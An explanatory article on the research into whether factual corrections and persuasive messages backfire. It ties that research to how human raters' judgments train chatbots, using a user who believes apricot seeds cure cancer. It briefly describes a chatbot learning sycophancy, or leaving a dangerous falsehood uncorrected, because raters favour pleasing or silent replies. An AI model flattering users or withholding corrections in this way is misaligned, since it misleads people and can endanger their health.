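# Can people predict when persuasion or correction will backfire?

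## What counts as backfire, and what a rater is asked to judge

In research on persuasion, a message backfires when it leaves its audience further from the position it argues for than a comparable audience that never received it. Psychologists also call this a boomerang effect. The idea comes up in fact-checking, in vaccine and climate campaigns, and in inoculation, which means warning people about misleading arguments and refuting a weak form of them before people meet the real ones. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, note that people often give backfire as a reason for not correcting misinformation. Whether people can predict backfire now also matters to AI developers, who train chatbots partly on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare texts. Training on these judgments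 could make a chatbot more tactful if raters can tell when a correction will backfire, or make it leave errors uncorrected if they can't.

### A correction that a rater might withhold

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a weekly shopping list and wants apricot seeds on it, "because they cure cancer". The claim is false and dangerous to act on. The seeds (kernels) contain amygdalin, which turns into cyanide after being eaten. In *Apricot kernels pose risk of cyanide poisoning*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) warns that an adult who eats more than three small raw kernels in one serving can exceed the safe level. Some sellers recommend ten a day for the general public and sixty for cancer patients. Researchers gave laetrile, a manufactured form of amygdalin, to 178 people with cancer and found no improvement in cancer growth, symptoms or lifespan, according to *Can Apricot Seeds Cure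 Cancer?*, a page on the patient-information site Breastcancer.org.

A rater compares three possible replies. The plain one tells the user that apricot seeds do not cure cancer and can cause cyanide poisoning. The softened one praises the user's interest in nutrition and adds that many doctors would question the cancer claim. The silent one supplies the shopping list without addressing the claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models answer users who state falsehoods, counts "is false" as explicit refutation and "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as indirect pushback. Models also mix in praise or confirm the claim as true or partly true. In these terms, the plain reply is pure refutation, and the softened reply combines indirect pushback with praise.

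The rater chooses silence and explains that the user "will only dig in".

That explanation contains a causal forecast that the user will believe in the seeds more strongly with the correction than without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user. If the user reads the correction and answers "I still believe it", that doesn't confirm the forecast, because the user might have believed just as firmly without the correction. "Dig in" is also vague. It could mean that the user won't change their mind, will get angry, or will come to believe the claim more strongly, and only the last is backfire.

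Large organisations have acted on forecasts of this kind. In *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, Facebook product manager Lyons (2017) announced that the company would stop putting "disputed" flags on false news stories and would show related articles next to them instead. Lyons cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs". Showing related articles resembles the softened reply more than the silent one. In *Does the "backfire effect" exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact described the extreme conclusion of this reasoning, which is that correcting anything is pointless if people only double down.

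### Measuring backfire against a control group

Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a correction, so they compare groups. They use random assignment, so chance decides who reads the correction and who joins the control group, which doesn't read it. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics, prior belief and everything else, including things nobody measured. A later gap between their averages, called the treatment effect, must come from the correction or from chance. Statistical tests can estimate how large a gap chance alone could plausibly produce.

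The two experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues in 2022 show the difference. In the first, they collected the correction and control groups in separate phases and had to check afterwards that the groups matched on age, education, gender and partisanship. In the second, they assigned people to groups at random, which tends to balance both those traits and any they didn't check.

Suppose people rate their belief in the apricot claim from 0 to 10. The control group averages 6.0 and the corrected group 5.0, so the treatment effect is a fall of 1.0 point. Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. If the SD is 2.5 points, the correction lowered belief by 0.4 SD. If the corrected group had averaged 6.5 instead, the correction would have backfired, raising belief by 0.5 points, or 0.2 SD.

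Some researchers also measure backfire against people's own earlier beliefs. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) count a correction as backfiring if belief ends up higher than in an uncorrected group or higher than the same people's belief beforehand. They discuss at length how regression to the mean can distort the before-and-after comparison. Someone whose belief is usually around 4 may tick 1 on Monday and will probably tick something higher on Friday, with or without a correction. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that rise as backfire. A control group that answers the same questions twice without a correction also rises, and subtracting its rise from the corrected group's leaves the effect of the correction.

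What counts as backfire also depends on the control group. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) had four conditions: participants saw only the claims, only the fact-checks, both, or neither. Comparing "only the fact-checks" with "neither" tests whether a correction creates a false belief in people who had never seen the claim. Comparing "both" with "only the claims" tests whether a correction reduces false belief in people who have seen it. The apricot user already believes the claim, so the rater is forecasting the second effect.

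### Outcomes that look like backfire

If both groups in the invented example average 6.0, the correction had a null effect. It failed to persuade but did not make the targeted belief worse, and the chatbot would have done just as well by saying nothing.

A partial correction is easier to mistake for backfire. When the corrected group averages 5.0, many of its members still believe in the seeds and will stubbornly defend the claim to anyone who talks to them. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from backfire and use its usual name, the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on misinformation even after a correction has weakened it. Belief can also fall at first and then gradually rise again over the following weeks. In either case the correction worked better than saying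 nothing, at least for a time, but the result can look the same as backfire to a rater reading the user's next reply.

Anger is a different kind of outcome, and researchers measure it with different questions. In the trial reported in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, viewers responded to statements such as "This message makes me feel irritated" and "The message tried to pressure me". Their answers measure how they felt about the message, and a separate question is needed to measure what they now believe about sugar. A user can throw the apricot seeds away after sending the chatbot a furious reply, or order more after thanking it politely.

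A message can also have second-order effects, which are consequences beyond its target belief, such as lost trust, general scepticism or the end of the conversation. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, tested for one they call illusory consensus, in which people who read a fact-check may stop believing the claim themselves but conclude that many others believe it. (They use "second-order" only for beliefs about other people's beliefs.) A rater might sensibly prefer the softened reply because a blunt one could drive the user away from a source of good advice. But that is a prediction about trust, and evidence about belief in apricot seeds can't settle it.

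### Three mechanisms

Familiarity backfire occurs when a correction increases belief in a false claim by repeating it and so making it more familiar. For example, "Apricot seeds do NOT cure cancer", from Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2020 review, repeats the link between the seeds and a cure. People tend to take familiar statements for true ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the account Ecker and colleagues describe, familiarity comes to mind automatically and lasts, whereas recalling that the claim was marked false takes effort and gets harder with time. Any backfire should therefore grow with delay. It should also be worst for people who first hear of a claim from its correction, since the first encounter adds the most familiarity.

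In worldview backfire, belief rises because the correction threatens the person's identity or convictions, which motivates them to defend the belief. They think up counter-arguments and may finish with more reasons for the belief than before. On this account, backfire should occur on issues people care about, and mainly among those with strong beliefs. Correcting the apricot claim might backfire this way with a user who has built a life around natural medicine, but probably not with one who saw the claim in a video last week.

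Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that a message provokes when it seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* summarises the theory of the psychologist Jack Brehm, who described reactance as an arousal that pushes people to win back the threatened freedom. According to *When Visual Communication Backfires*, people first have a freedom, then perceive a threat to it, such as social pressure from a persuader, and then experience reactance. Because pressure is the trigger, "you must stop eating these" should provoke more reactance than "these contain cyanide". Reactance is a state of mind that can lead either to backfire or to a bad mood and a corrected belief.

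The mechanisms call for different remedies, which is a problem for a rater who senses only that something will go wrong. A gentler tone might reduce reactance, but it doesn't reduce familiarity, because the softened reply still mentions seeds and cancer, and its hedges could leave the reader with less of a correction to remember. It can help against worldview backfire only if the manner of the correction, rather than the fact, threatens the reader. These three mechanisms also don't cover every possibility. Prike and colleagues consider a news report that denies, unprompted, that a footballer is missing a match because of a failed drug test, which may lead some readers to wonder why anyone needed to deny it.

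### Four questions a rater may be answering

A rater who marks down the plain reply could be answering any of these:

- Will the average reader move the wrong way?
- Will this reader move the wrong way?
- Which of two messages works better?
- Do I like this message?

An experiment with a control group can directly test whether a message backfires for the average reader. But if backfire is rare, as most experiments on corrections suggest, a rater can build an excellent record on this question by never predicting it, without being able to spot exceptions.

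Raters often care more about how a particular reader will respond, but no experiment can settle that for one person. Suppose that a correction lowers belief by 2 points in 70 readers and raises it by 1 point in the other 30. The average falls by 1.1 points, so the correction works on average, but someone who predicts that it will strengthen the belief of a given member of the 30 is also right. Researchers get closer by estimating effects for subgroups, such as people who distrust doctors, but the smaller samples make chance findings more likely. In the 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues criticize news media and science blogs for applying backfire findings from subgroups to whole populations, which may respond differently.

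Choosing between the plain and the softened reply means judging their relative strength, which requires no untreated group. If the plain reply lowers belief by 1.0 point and the softened one by 0.6, both help, and the plain one works better. A rater who judges wording well might rank the two correctly while wrongly believing that both do harm. Silence is the control condition, so choosing between the plain reply and silence means judging whether the plain reply backfires, provided that the rater is thinking about belief in the seeds and not about courtesy.

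Liking is a rater's own reaction to a message. It is easily confused with perceived persuasiveness, which is a rater's judgment of how persuasive a message is or will be. A rater who says "nobody would listen to that" may mean "I didn't enjoy reading it". Experiments are needed to determine whether judgments of persuasiveness match measured effects.

Even a careful test of raters can mix these skills up. Researchers often score forecasts by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that they lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Correlation stays the same if every forecast is off by the same amount. Suppose three corrections lower belief by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points, and a rater forecasts no change for the first, a rise of 0.5 for the second and a rise of 1.0 for the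 third. The correlation between forecasts and effects is 1, even though the rater predicted backfire for two corrections that worked. Another rater who forecasts a one-point fall for every correction gets all three directions right but doesn't distinguish strong corrections from weak ones.

### How ratings become a training signal

Developers use judgments like these to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps. Developers collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty that stops it drifting too far from where it started. The reward model is a second model that predicts what raters would prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that using it in place of raters during training reduces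 the amount of direct human input developers have to pay for.

Raters usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. In the standard formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

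where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each reply, and a lead of one point means about 73% for the leader. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible.

The formula leaves out the rater's reasons. A rater who passed over the plain correction because, after thinking it through, they expected it to backfire contributes the same data point as one who just found it rude. If enough raters choose what pleases them, or what would please the user, the chatbot can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

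The formula also depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale has no zero point that could stand for "no effect on the reader". A choice between the plain and the softened reply can't show whether the rater expects both to help or both to backfire. Pairs that include the silent reply can show this, but the rater's expectation is still a guess.

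Raters have to guess how a reply will turn out. Its value often depends on what the user does next, but evaluators normally give their feedback before that happens, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS*. They call this foresight. In their example, a shopper is delighted with a chatbot's optimistic advice and later regrets the purchase. They propose using hindsight instead, where evaluators see a real or simulated outcome before they rate the reply. The rater in the apricot case has only foresight and never learns whether the user ate the seeds.

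## Experiments on corrections: how often they backfire

Experimenters can ask their readers afterwards what they believe, which the rater in the apricot case could not do. Early experiments found a striking case of backfire, but later attempts to find more have mostly failed.

### Corrections that contradict people's politics

Much of the worry about backfire goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler. They ran four experiments in autumn 2005 and spring 2006, using mock news articles. Every participant read a misleading claim from a politician, and a randomly chosen group also read a correction in the same article. Because the control group read the claim too, the experiments tested whether a correction helps people who have already read a misleading claim.

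In the famous experiment, participants read an article containing the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Some also read a correction describing the 2004 Duelfer Report, which concluded that Iraq had no such weapons before the American invasion. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived. Among conservatives, 34% of those who read only the claim believed this, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction, according to a *Washington Post* summary that Nyhan reproduced in *Corrections research in Washington Post*.

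Nyhan and Reifler had expected a worldview backfire of this kind, so they let the effect of a correction vary with ideology:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 I + \beta_3 (C \times I) + \beta_4 K$$

Here $Y$ is agreement with the false claim, $C$ is 1 for people who read the correction and 0 for everyone else, $I$ is ideology on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and $K$ is political knowledge. The effect of the correction on a person with ideology $I$ is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 I$. Suppose ideology runs from −3 to 3, $\beta_1$ is −0.2 and $\beta_3$ is 0.3. The correction then lowers agreement by 1.1 points among the very liberal and 0.2 among centrists, but backfires among the very conservative, raising agreement by 0.7. If the sample is balanced, the correction still lowers agreement on average.

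The model assumes that each step along the ideology scale changes the effect by the same amount. The estimate for very conservative readers therefore depends partly on how liberals and centrists answered, and it can be wrong if the true pattern isn't a straight line. The raw percentages for conservatives don't rely on that assumption, but they come from only part of the sample.

The Iraq result also changed when Nyhan and Reifler tested the belief about Iraqi weapons again in their second study. This time they found evidence that conservatives would give it up. Their explanation is that people give up a politically convenient belief more readily once the public and the press widely regard it as discredited.

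Other researchers then tested for backfire on many more topics. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, described early results that Wood and Porter presented that year. They had shown 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it stopped backfiring when they used simpler wording. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) brought the total to five experiments, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them chosen because they divide Americans politically. Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections could trigger backfire.

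Wood and Porter also looked at ideological groups separately. Corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). On the other issues, the experiments didn't detect a clear improvement. These null results were more common among liberals and conservatives than among moderates, as one would expect if strong partisans resist corrections somewhat more.

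The scale of this work matters because small subgroups produce false alarms. Three ideological groups and 52 issues make 156 comparisons. Even if corrections had no effect, about eight of those comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% threshold, roughly four of them in the direction of backfire. A researcher who runs a few experiments, divides the sample several ways and reports the most striking group can easily end up reporting one of these chance results. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that, as far as they know, every reported worldview backfire comes from a subgroup analysis, and that the kind of subgroup differs from study to study. Their list of later studies that failed to find the effect includes work by Nyhan himself.

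### Arguments as well as facts

If people defend their convictions by arguing against whatever threatens them, both policy arguments and factual corrections should backfire. In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence and concluded that the two groups had moved further apart. But they relied on asking people how their views had changed, and someone who feels more certain after an argument may report a change that a direct question about the death penalty wouldn't show.

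Guess and Coppock redesigned that study, as Coppock recounts in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021). They randomly varied the evidence people saw and asked directly about their attitudes. They also ran experiments on the minimum wage and on gun control. Information that contradicted people's views did not push them in the opposite direction in any of the three experiments.

Coppock's book draws on 23 survey experiments, some new and others repeats or fresh analyses of other researchers' work. In one experiment with typical results, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby asked some people to read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, argued for a 14.5% flat tax. A control group read nothing. Both groups then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The researchers ran it with 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do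 small paid tasks, and with 518 policy professionals such as journalists, lawyers and political staff.

On Mechanical Turk, Republicans in the control group rated the flat tax over a point higher than Democrats did. The article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among the professionals, where the parties started about two and a half points apart, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats. The estimate for Democratic professionals is the least certain. Its standard error is 0.20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.68, so they may not have moved at all. The other three groups clearly moved towards the senator's position, including the Democrats on Mechanical Turk, who had partisan reasons to resist it.

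Coppock calls this pattern persuasion in parallel. On a graph, the lines for the two parties start at different heights and slope the same way. They need not be exactly parallel, and in this example Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved about twice as far as Democrats. Coppock's weaker claim is that the lines don't slope in opposite directions, and none of the experiments in the book contradicts it. Effects are usually small, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. After ten days, they have typically faded to between a third and a half of their original size.

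Coppock's claim covers only facts and arguments, since news that a party supports a policy can reduce support for it among the party's opponents. Coppock accepts that some of the backfires reported by other researchers are probably real, but thinks they are "definitely not the norm".

Coppock suggests that backfire seems plausible because theorists have confused how people feel about a message with how it affects them. People often dislike arguments against their own side and say so, which looks like rejection. Yet in these experiments they moved towards arguments they disliked as well as arguments they liked. A rater who predicts that the apricot user "will only dig in" may correctly expect an irritated reply but wrongly infer from it that the correction will strengthen the user's belief.

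### Corrections that repeat the claim

There is less evidence for familiarity backfire. Ecker and colleagues trace it to a single clear demonstration, an experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz that was never published in a journal. Participants read a flyer of "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later they misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine were more negative than those of people who hadn't seen the flyer. Because of such results, journalists and teachers were warned for years not to repeat a false claim while correcting it.

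Attempts to repeat this result have mostly failed. In 2017, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala reported what would be a second case, in which a myths-and-facts format strengthened the belief that vaccines cause autism. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried to replicate that finding in 2023 and found no backfire.

A stricter test uses claims that are new to readers, since familiarity backfire should be strongest for these. Ecker and colleagues' 2020 experiments included people who saw only the fact-checks. The first experiment produced a small backfire, but across the series, people who read corrections of new claims generally believed those claims no more than people who had seen neither claim nor correction.

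Prike and colleagues followed this up in three experiments with "standalone" corrections, which deny a claim that readers haven't previously encountered. They measured how far people relied on the false claim when reasoning about the events. The corrections didn't backfire immediately or after a week. There were some mixed signs of backfire among readers who were sceptical of the correction, like the football fan who wonders why anyone needed to deny a failed drug test. That kind of backfire would come from suspicion rather than familiarity, so it would persist even if the correction avoided repeating the claim.

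Research on teaching points the same way. *The effectiveness of refutation text*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 76 studies and 294 effects, found that texts refuting a scientific misconception had a consistent advantage over texts that didn't refute one. A refutation normally has to mention the misconception, which could make it more familiar. If that did more harm than the refutation did good, the refutation texts should have done worse. The meta-analysis compared two kinds of text, so it can't show on its own that either is better than no text, but it gives writers little reason to leave the misconception out.

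The apricot reply can therefore say "apricot seeds do not cure cancer" with little risk that repeating the claim will backfire, especially since the user brought it up.

### How measurement error can look like backfire

Reports of backfire keep appearing partly because people's answers to survey questions vary from day to day even when they haven't changed their minds.

Suppose a correction works on every single reader, improving each one's belief by exactly 0.3 points. The researcher measures belief before and after, and each measurement contains a random error with an SD of 1 point. The change that the researcher sees in a reader is

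$$\text{observed change} = 0.3 + e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}}$$

where a positive number means movement towards the truth. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2, and the observed changes have an SD of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41 points. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the share of readers who seem to move the wrong way is

$$P(\text{observed change} < 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.3}{1.41}\right) \approx 0.42$$

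where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. About 42% of readers appear to backfire, though the correction helped all of them.

In a control group that saw no correction and had no real change in views, error alone would make half the readers seem to move the wrong way. The correction therefore reduces the apparent backfire rate from 50% to 42%. The average change is much more trustworthy than the individual changes because the errors largely cancel out. In a group of 1,000 readers, the average would be close to 0.3, with a standard error of only about 0.04.

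Better measurement also lowers the apparent backfire rate. If the researcher asks four separate questions about the belief each time and averages the answers, the error SD falls from 1 to 0.5 and the rate drops to about 34%, assuming the errors in those answers are independent. The rate would reach zero only with very precise measurement. If someone used these individual changes as labels to train a model, the labels would be mostly noise.

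Swire-Thompson and colleagues checked whether real backfire findings depend on noise in this way. They ran two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, who rated 21 false claims mixed with 21 true ones on a scale from 0 to 10. The claims ranged from one about the causes of the gender pay gap to one that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. People in the correction group read a short explanation after each false claim. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later, which should have given both familiarity and worldview effects time to develop.

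The researchers used the control group's two sets of ratings to measure how reliable the ratings of each claim were. The ratings were reliable if people who believed a claim strongly the first time tended to believe it strongly three weeks later. For each claim, the researchers counted how many people in the correction group had raised their belief by at least two points. They ignored one-point rises because a person might be hesitating between two numbers.

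Corrections appeared to backfire much more often on claims with less reliable ratings. Reliability accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire rates between claims in one experiment (r = −0.61) and 53% in the other (r = −0.73). Even a well-written question can get unreliable answers if people have no firm belief about the subject. Few Americans have a settled opinion about Marmite, for example, so their answers may vary.

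In the first experiment, belief rose by two points or more in 12.65% of cases with a correction and 24.03% of cases without one (the control group). In the second, the figures were about 14% and 25%. (The published text reverses these two percentages, but the accompanying test and the conclusion make the order clear.) The correction group alone would suggest that roughly one rating in eight "backfired", but comparing it with the control group shows that corrections prevented about half of such rises. No single claim had a significantly higher rate of these rises with a correction than without one.

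The control group in this comparison wasn't quite untreated, because rating a claim means reading it. Belief in the false claims rose slightly in that group over the three weeks, as the illusory truth effect predicts, so a correction could look effective only because the control group's beliefs had become less accurate. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the control group's first ratings. Corrected readers still believed the false claims much less, by nearly 1.2 SD. The Marmite claim was the only exception in 42 comparisons (21 claims in two experiments), and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

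If the worldview account is right, corrections should backfire most on important and strongly held beliefs. In the same data, importance made no detectable difference, and belief was, if anything, more likely to rise when it had been weak at the start, as would be expected from regression to the mean. The familiarity account had slightly more support. Backfire rates were higher for claims that were new to people and for claims that gained belief through repetition in the control group, but these claims also had the least reliable ratings. In a combined analysis of the second experiment, reliability explained 71% of the variation and novelty added less than 7 percentage points. In the first experiment, novelty added nothing detectable. Twenty-one claims are too few to separate such closely related factors with confidence.

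Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2020 review of earlier research examined 72 outcome measures. Half used a single question, and half combined several. The single-question measures, which are usually noisier, accounted for 81% of the reported backfires.

### A recent claim of frequent backfire

Müller and Holzinger (2026) argue in a preprint, *When Truth Misleads*, that fact-checks harden false beliefs when the reader doesn't share the fact-checker's ideas about which sources deserve trust. They divided 45 Austrian university students into a group that read conventional fact-checks, one that read an analysis of how a claim fits with the outlooks of different communities, and a control group. They counted any movement away from the truth as backfire, which can produce a high rate. The rate was 39.3% for the fact-checks and 13.6% for the analysis.

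The control group, which read nothing, had a backfire rate of 25.9%. Since these students had no correction to react against, this figure roughly measures how often answers drift the wrong way on their own. In the smallest control subgroup, students with little trust in institutions, two-thirds of the ratings "backfired". The rate for fact-checks was about 13 percentage points higher than for the control group (22 of 56 ratings against 15 of 58). A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight even if every rating came from a different person, and the evidence is weaker still because each student rated several claims. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 45 students rating three claims each can supply at most 135 ratings, but Müller and Holzinger analyse 158.

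On average, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved towards or away from the truth. Two of the three claims were true, so only the fact-checks of the third, a false claim about the health effects of 5G, were corrections. On that claim, belief moved 1.00 point towards the truth with the conventional fact-check and 0.32 points towards it in the control group, but 0.12 points away from it with the alternative fact-check.

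One result looks odd enough to deserve a larger test. After a fact-check confirmed a true claim about mRNA vaccines and DNA, students moved 1.42 points away from it, compared with 0.20 in the control group. The difference is large even for groups of about 20. But it is one comparison among many in a very small study, and it concerns people turning against a true statement that a fact-checker endorsed, rather than clinging to a false one after a correction.

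### The dispute over science corrections

A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín poses a more serious challenge to the optimistic picture. They pooled experiments on misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to debunk it were "on average, not successful". They estimated the effect at 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.43, which includes zero, so the data were compatible with no effect. After they fixed coding errors, the estimate fell to 0.11, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.26.

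This number combines the effect of the correction with the persistence of the misinformation. Suppose that people who have never heard the apricot claim rate it 2 out of 10, people who have just read it rate it 6, and people who have read both the claim and a correction rate it 4. The correction effect is 2 points, because the correction lowered belief from 6 to 4. Persistence is also 2 points, because belief is still 2 points higher than if people had never read the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign, so the two effects combine to zero in this example, even though the correction removed half of the increase in belief.

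Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. It would be strange to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They argue that combining the two effects produced the null result. They add that about 35% of the papers they found citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that science corrections have little or no effect.

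Chan and Albarracín accept that corrections reduce belief. When analyzed separately, their correction effect is 0.39 SD, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.50, and the persistence of misinformation is 0.34 SD. In their reply to Butler and colleagues (2025), they defend combining the two. They wanted to know whether debunking removes the influence of misinformation, which is a higher standard than reducing it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining them let the researchers use far more data. They also saw signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections seemed to leave failed corrections unpublished, while researchers who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where the misinformation had little lasting influence. They argue that combining the two sets gave a more balanced picture.

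Because of publication bias, the true effect of corrections on science beliefs may be smaller than 0.39 SD. That would justify lowering the estimate of the correction effect, but not subtracting a different quantity from it. An independent re-analysis, *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results, but it also found that the effect became significant under other statistical methods and found less sign of publication bias.

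Chan and Albarracín write that a negative combined score would signal backfire, which could also mislead a rater. If the corrected group in the apricot example had averaged 5 instead of 4, the correction effect would be +1 and the persistence −3. The combined score would be negative, even though the correction had lowered belief by a point compared with leaving the claim alone. When a chatbot's user already believes the claim, that reduction is what matters, because the chatbot can't go back and stop the user from hearing it.

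The two camps agree on more than their exchange suggests. Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, who are on opposite sides, co-wrote *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. The camps disagree about whether to judge a correction by how much belief it removes or how much remains. Neither measure provides evidence that science corrections make the average reader worse off.

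### Weak corrections and rare exceptions

Corrections can have little effect. In *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation*, 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom judged social media posts containing false claims, some with a brief correction from another user underneath. In Brazil and India, the corrections slightly reduced belief, often by too little to be statistically significant. In the United Kingdom, the reductions were even smaller, at most 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Adding a link to a fact-check made little difference. A chatbot that answered the apricot claim with a single dismissive line might do no better, but it could fix that by giving a fuller correction rather than staying silent.

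The effect of a correction also fades. Suppose the apricot correction lowers belief from 6 to 4, and three weeks later belief has risen back to 5.5. If uncorrected readers are still at 6, the correction still helps somewhat. Swire-Thompson and colleagues followed up after three weeks and found no claim that corrected readers reliably believed more than uncorrected readers did.

These findings don't rule out backfire in some individuals, and even a perfect experiment couldn't rule it out completely. Suppose half the readers in a control group rate a claim 3 and half rate it 7, while in the corrected group half rate it 2 and half rate it 6. The correction may have lowered everyone's belief by one point. Or it may have lowered belief from 7 to 2 in half the readers and raised it from 3 to 6 in the other half. Both would produce the same ratings and the same average fall of one point, so a larger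 sample can't distinguish between them.

Asking people for their beliefs before a correction makes it much easier to rule out the possibility that the average hides large shifts in opposite directions. If people who began near 7 end up near 6 and those who began near 3 end up near 2, the two groups have not swapped places. Wood and Porter's separate results for liberals, moderates and conservatives similarly show that the overall average doesn't conceal a backfire in one ideological group. Each of these checks still relies on averages within smaller groups, and a few people in a group could be moving the other way.

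If such people are rare enough, a comparison of group averages won't reveal them. Suppose 2% of readers react to a correction by believing the claim 2 points more strongly, which changes the group average by 0.04 points. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2.5, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 0.11 points.

The results also depend on who took part. Most of these experiments recruited ordinary people from survey websites, few of whom would have organised their whole lives around natural medicine. Swire-Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't seek out extreme conspiracy believers. They also point out that the great majority of studies that did report backfire used similar samples, so a more committed audience can't explain those earlier findings.

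To test whether a rater can recognise the exceptions, a researcher could ask the rater to name, before anyone sees a correction, the readers whose belief in a false claim it would strengthen. The researcher would then show the correction to a random half of those readers. If the rater is right, that half will end up believing the claim more strongly than the other half.

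## Experiments on reactance and partisan endorsements

Factual corrections rarely backfire, but people who write messages often also tell readers what to do, or add that a well-known politician recommends it. Orders may provoke reactance by seeming to threaten readers' freedom to choose, and a politician's name may put off anyone who dislikes the politician. In experiments, forceful wording reliably annoys people but seldom turns them against the advice. But some political endorsements have made people less willing to do what the politician endorsed.

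### How a threat to freedom could cause backfire

In Brehm's 1966 theory, a threat to a freedom arouses reactance, which drives people to restore that freedom. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that reactance should be stronger the more people value the threatened freedom. The apricot user could restore it directly by eating more seeds, which would be backfire. But people can also restore a freedom indirectly, for example by insulting the source, denying the danger, watching others do the forbidden thing or exercising a related freedom. A message can therefore arouse reactance without backfiring. The user might call the chatbot a mouthpiece for drug companies and still stop eating the seeds.

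Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, and for years researchers blamed it whenever a message failed. In 2005, Dillard and Shen developed a measure in which participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they thought while reading it. Assistants then count the negative thoughts. Because bad grammar or an ugly font can also annoy a reader, later researchers recommended asking separately whether the message threatened the reader's freedom, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me".

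### The same advice in two tones

To provoke reactance, experimenters use controlling language, with phrases such as "you must" and "it is impossible to deny". They compare it with autonomy-supporting language, which leaves the decision to the reader. The apricot advice could take either form:

- **Controlling:** "You must stop eating apricot seeds. It is impossible to deny that they can cause cyanide poisoning."
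- **Autonomy-supporting:** "Apricot seeds can cause cyanide poisoning, so consider leaving them off your list. The choice is yours."

Both versions describe the same danger with the same certainty. Reynolds-Tylus also lists "perhaps", "possibly" and "maybe" among the gentler words. These soften the advice when they are attached to it, as in "perhaps leave them out", but "perhaps they are poisonous" makes the danger sound less certain.

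Ending a message about exercise with "The choice is yours" made students feel less threatened by it, but a similar ending made no difference in radio advertisements for organ donation. Shen had more success in 2015 by offering students two ways to protect their skin instead of one.

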